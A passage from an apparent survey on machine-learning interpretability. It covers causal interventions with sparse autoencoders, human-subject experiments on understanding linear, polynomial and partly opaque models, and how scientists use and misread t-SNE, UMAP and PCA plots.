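The researcher could have caught this by replacing the whole state with one that occurs naturally. Changing (1, 0) to (−1, 0) leaves the output at 0. Gurnee and colleagues substituted average states for real character counts, both across the whole state and within the six dimensions. They also compared removing the counting subspace with removing random ones, to check that the damage didn't come just from disturbing the model.

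Edits made through a sparse autoencoder need one more precaution. If a researcher changes a feature and passes the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer, the model also loses everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that would be a third of the variance outside the first component. A safer edit keeps the original state and adds only the change,

x + D(z′ − z)

where z′ is the edited list of feature strengths. If z′ equals z, the state stays exactly as it was, so any change in the output comes from the edit.

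## Studies of people reading models and plots

How easy a model is to understand depends partly on who is reading it, so researchers have also tested people. In the most thorough experiments, seeing two coefficients helped people predict a linear model's output, but seeing eight made them slightly worse at it. Most participants were laypeople or students working with small models. The few studies of large networks showed people only a handful of features.

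### Guessing a linear model's output

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They preregistered the experiments, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model:

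price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

A second version kept these coefficients and added six inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. After rounding, the two versions gave the same estimate for almost every apartment. Some participants saw the coefficients, and others saw only the estimates. Since everyone saw the same apartments, differences between the groups should come from how the researchers presented the model.

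In the first experiment, 1,250 people practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's estimate, saw the real one and gave their own. (One group had no model and only estimated prices.) The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, to check that New York's prices weren't confusing people. Showing the coefficients changed the error in guessing the model's estimate as follows:

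| Version of the model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 0.63 lower | 0.76 lower |
| Eight inputs | 0.18 higher | 0.31 higher |

These figures follow from the published test statistics and are in standard deviations of the error among participants. If errors are normally distributed, an effect of 0.63 means someone who saw the two coefficients would guess better than someone who didn't about 67% of the time.

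People did worse with the coefficients than without them even when the model had only eight inputs, which is very few by the standards of machine learning. People working in their heads seem to reach the limit of what Lipton calls simulatability at a small number of inputs. The number of inputs may not be the only cause, though. The eight-input version had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to compensate for its correlation with the number of bedrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this may have confused people.

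### Following the model

The researchers expected people to follow the two-input model with visible coefficients more closely than the eight-input model with hidden ones. On typical apartments, the difference was less than 0.1 standard deviations in each of the first three experiments and never statistically significant. People would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's estimates.

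The third experiment, with 1,000 people, also measured how far participants moved toward the model. They first estimated every price without knowing that a model existed, and revised their estimates after seeing the model's. If u1 is the first estimate, u2 the revised one and m the model's, the weight of advice is

|u2 − u1| / |m − u1|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees an estimate of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has moved halfway to the estimate, which is a weight of 0.5. This measure also showed no significant difference between the two groups. Another group was told that the estimates came from a human expert, and followed them about as closely as people who were told that they came from a model.

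Those comparisons change both the number of inputs and whether the coefficients are visible. The published tables also allow a comparison of visible with hidden coefficients across both versions of the model. In the third experiment, people who saw the coefficients gave the model's advice about 0.2 standard deviations more weight. In the first, those who saw them followed the model slightly less closely on typical apartments. So the coefficients may have affected how far people followed the model, but not in a consistent direction.

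### Catching the model's mistakes

To test whether people notice errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom even when there is only one bedroom. People without a model gave lower estimates. Among those with a model, people who saw the coefficients often stayed closer to the inflated price:

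| Experiment | How much closer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First | 0.19 |
| Second, with lower prices | 0.34 |
| Third, where people made their own estimates first | 0.01 |
| Fourth, without a warning | 0.37 |
| Fourth, with a warning | 0.00 |

In a milder case, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people departed from the model's estimate.

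Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations for the harm, anchoring and information overload. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number just seen or stated. In the first two experiments, people who saw the two coefficients could accurately guess the model's inflated estimate, and their guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. The information overload explanation is that people busy with the coefficients overlook the unusual number of bathrooms.

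The fourth experiment tested these explanations with 800 people and only the two-input model. Participants no longer guessed the model's estimate, which removed that anchor, but seeing the coefficients still did harm. Half of the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, people who saw the coefficients departed from the model's estimate as much as people who didn't.

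This is good evidence that the coefficients drew attention away from the apartment. "Overload" may be too strong a word, since the model had only two coefficients and the researchers didn't measure mental effort. The result was weaker for a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. There the warning reduced the effect of the coefficients from 0.35 to 0.16, a difference that could be due to chance.

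The coefficients did help the researchers, who could see the large coefficient on bathrooms and so knew which apartments the model would get wrong. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. Visible coefficients may therefore be more useful for finding a model's faults than for making one decision after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the model's details until someone requests them.

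All the models in these experiments were linear, including those with hidden coefficients. The experiments therefore measure what people gain from seeing coefficients, and don't compare a linear model with a network.

### Choosing the more accurate model

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 people on Mechanical Turk saw explanations of two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the one they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was the right answer.

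Each explanation was a bar chart of the most important inputs. For some participants the charts came from ridge or lasso regression, which are linear models with a penalty on large weights. For others they came from SHAP applied to a black-box model, or showed random numbers as a placebo. The "dense" data had 19 numeric inputs, and the "sparse" data added eight more, six of which encoded categories. The percentages of correct choices were:

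| Explanation | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

People shown the placebo should have scored about 50% on both kinds of data. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people who learned nothing from the chart chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, although the instructions warned against this. Choosing this way gives the right answer for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, almost exactly the placebo scores. If people did choose this way, those who saw ridge explanations of the sparse data did worse than those who had no information.

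Dinu and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for differences between people and between examples. With everything else equal, ridge did best, but on the sparse data it did worst and SHAP did best. On the dense data, the scores for ridge, lasso and SHAP are within three points, and each is based on roughly 1,000 answers, so their ranking is uncertain. The much larger reversal on sparse data suggests that a linear model's advantage can depend on the data as well as on the model.

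The number of inputs in the chart, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect on people's choices. The estimate was 0.02 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.06. If this is the effect of each additional input, the upper end of the interval would mean an increase from 50% to about 75% correct between 1 input and 19, so the effect could still be large. This result is consistent with the apartment experiments, because a person can be good at predicting a model's output but unable to judge whether it is right.

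### Interactions and partly opaque models

In the apartment experiments, every input had a separate effect. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) tested whether people can also use explanations that include interactions between inputs. The models classified photographs of birds from attributes such as the shape of the beak. Participants studied eight photographs with explanations, then saw five new explanations without the photographs and guessed which of two species the model had chosen. Each experiment had 150 participants.

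With seven terms in each explanation, people guessed correctly 71% of the time for a polynomial model, 67% for a linear model and 65% for a network explained by LIME. On average, about three of the polynomial's seven terms were interactions between two attributes. People therefore guessed at least as well with a few interactions as with a purely linear list. For both the polynomial and LIME, accuracy was highest with seven terms and fell with longer explanations.

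The evidence that the polynomial was *better* than the linear model is weak. Dubey and colleagues used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.038, and a two-sided test would give about 0.076. They also dropped everyone who got the first question wrong, which may have removed inattentive people but could also have removed people the explanations failed to help.

In *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 57 students to rate how easy several models were to understand. In one model, six inputs each had a separate contribution, and an unexplained black-box term made up 10% of the prediction. Students rated it almost as easy as a linear model with seven inputs, and easier than one with 14. When the black-box term made up 40% of the prediction, the ratings fell, and some students called the model vague.

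The differences were small, and a rating doesn't show whether a person can use a model correctly. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the simple model with visible coefficients than in the eight-input model with hidden ones, but they followed both models' predictions equally closely. The students' preference for six inputs and a small black box therefore shows what people find acceptable, which may differ from what they understand.

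A newer paper, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, includes a study of 25 people, from novices to experts, who read models in which an input can have several curves. They answered 83.2% of the warm-up questions correctly, so people can learn to read such models, at least in simple cases. But the warm-up used an artificial model, and everyone saw the new design before the older one, so the results don't allow a fair comparison of the two.

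*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares linear models with three or six inputs to decision trees that are two or three questions deep. Participants predict the output of an AI system that these simpler models imitate. Each imitation agrees with the system 90% of the time, so even a person who applied it perfectly would be wrong 10% of the time. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people forecast demand for rental bikes and choose whether to rely on a model. The experiment varies whether they can see how the model works and whether they can adjust its forecasts, which helps separate the effect of understanding a model from the effect of controlling it.

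*CoAX* (2026) varies the number of inputs from one to nine, but uses simulated participants. Such simulations can help researchers choose which experiments to run, but they can't replace tests on people because their results depend on assumptions about how people reason.

### Reading features of large networks

A few studies have shown people features from inside large networks. In *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 experts read descriptions of 12 features from the early, middle and late layers of a language model. The study compared formats for describing a feature, so it can show which format people find clearer, but not how well they understand the network.

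Chiaburu and colleagues asked 21 people to interpret two features that a sparse autoencoder had found in an image model. One feature responded to leafless branches and the other to bodies of water. Participants looked at five photographs that strongly activated each feature, named what the photographs had in common, and then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to parts of other images.

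The researchers had simplified the scores and limited the study to two features, but participants still took 25 minutes on average. At that rate, one person working without a break would need almost 240 years to go through the 10 million features in the autoencoder that helped explain how a language model counts characters. Other features could take longer, since branches and water are easy to recognize in photographs.

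### How scientists use two-dimensional plots

Evidence about readers of plots comes mostly from published papers. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, first counted citations of 78 methods in 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering. The most cited methods were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They then closely read 71 papers, of which 20 were from biology, 20 from chemistry, 17 from business and 14 from physics, and recorded what each paper's text and captions drew from its plot. A paper could do several of these things:

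| What the paper discussed | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between clusters | 65% |
| The meaning of axes or regions of the plot | 48% |
| The relation between position and another variable, such as a known category | 41% |
| A single cluster | 32% |
| A single point | 13% |
| Several individual points | 11% |
| Outliers | 7% |

Cashman and colleagues conclude that misinterpretation is common. But the table doesn't give an error rate, because some of these readings are legitimate for one method and not for another. The axes of a PCA plot are directions in the data, so it makes sense to ask what they mean. In t-SNE, only the distances between plotted points matter, so rotating the plot makes it no better or worse, and its axes have no meaning. Similarly, it is reasonable to compare two clusters to see whether they differ, but risky to judge how far apart they are.

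The sample also includes only papers with more than five citations whose text was easy to obtain. With 71 papers, the 65% figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. The biology plots are probably the most relevant to neural networks, because their data had about 2,200 dimensions on average, compared with 19 in business and 12 in physics.

In many papers, scientists used a plot to confirm something they already expected, for example by coloring the points by a known category and checking that the colors separated. A scientist who tries several methods or settings and publishes the plot with the clearest separation can easily overstate the evidence, even if every reader interprets that plot correctly.

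Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, studied a different group, researchers who build interactive systems for exploring data. They reviewed 136 papers in that field and interviewed 12 researchers who often use dimensionality reduction. They consider judging distances between points or clusters from t-SNE or UMAP a misuse, and report that it is common. They warn that an error in one plot of an interactive system can spread to the charts linked to it.

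Jeon and colleagues illustrate the problem with data that are already two-dimensional, so the original can be plotted next to the results. t-SNE and UMAP separate the clusters well but fail to preserve their densities and the distances between them. Two other methods, densMAP and UMATO, preserve both better. Since the data already fit in two dimensions, the distortion must come from what t-SNE and UMAP are designed to preserve.

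### Measuring viewers' errors

Reviews of papers show what authors wrote about their plots, but measuring how often viewers misread them requires an experiment with data whose structure is known. Cashman and colleagues cite three sets of guidelines based on user studies, by Etemadpour, Xia, Sedlmair and their coauthors. Tasks in this line of work include finding the cluster closest to a given point and estimating how many points a cluster contains. Researchers can score these tasks because they have right answers.

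Scientists seem to use their plots for different tasks from those tested in earlier work. Cashman and colleagues rarely saw anyone count points or clusters. The most common use was comparing clusters, which was not an explicit task in the earlier work they examined. We might therefore learn little from error rates on the existing tasks about the mistakes that matter most in practice.
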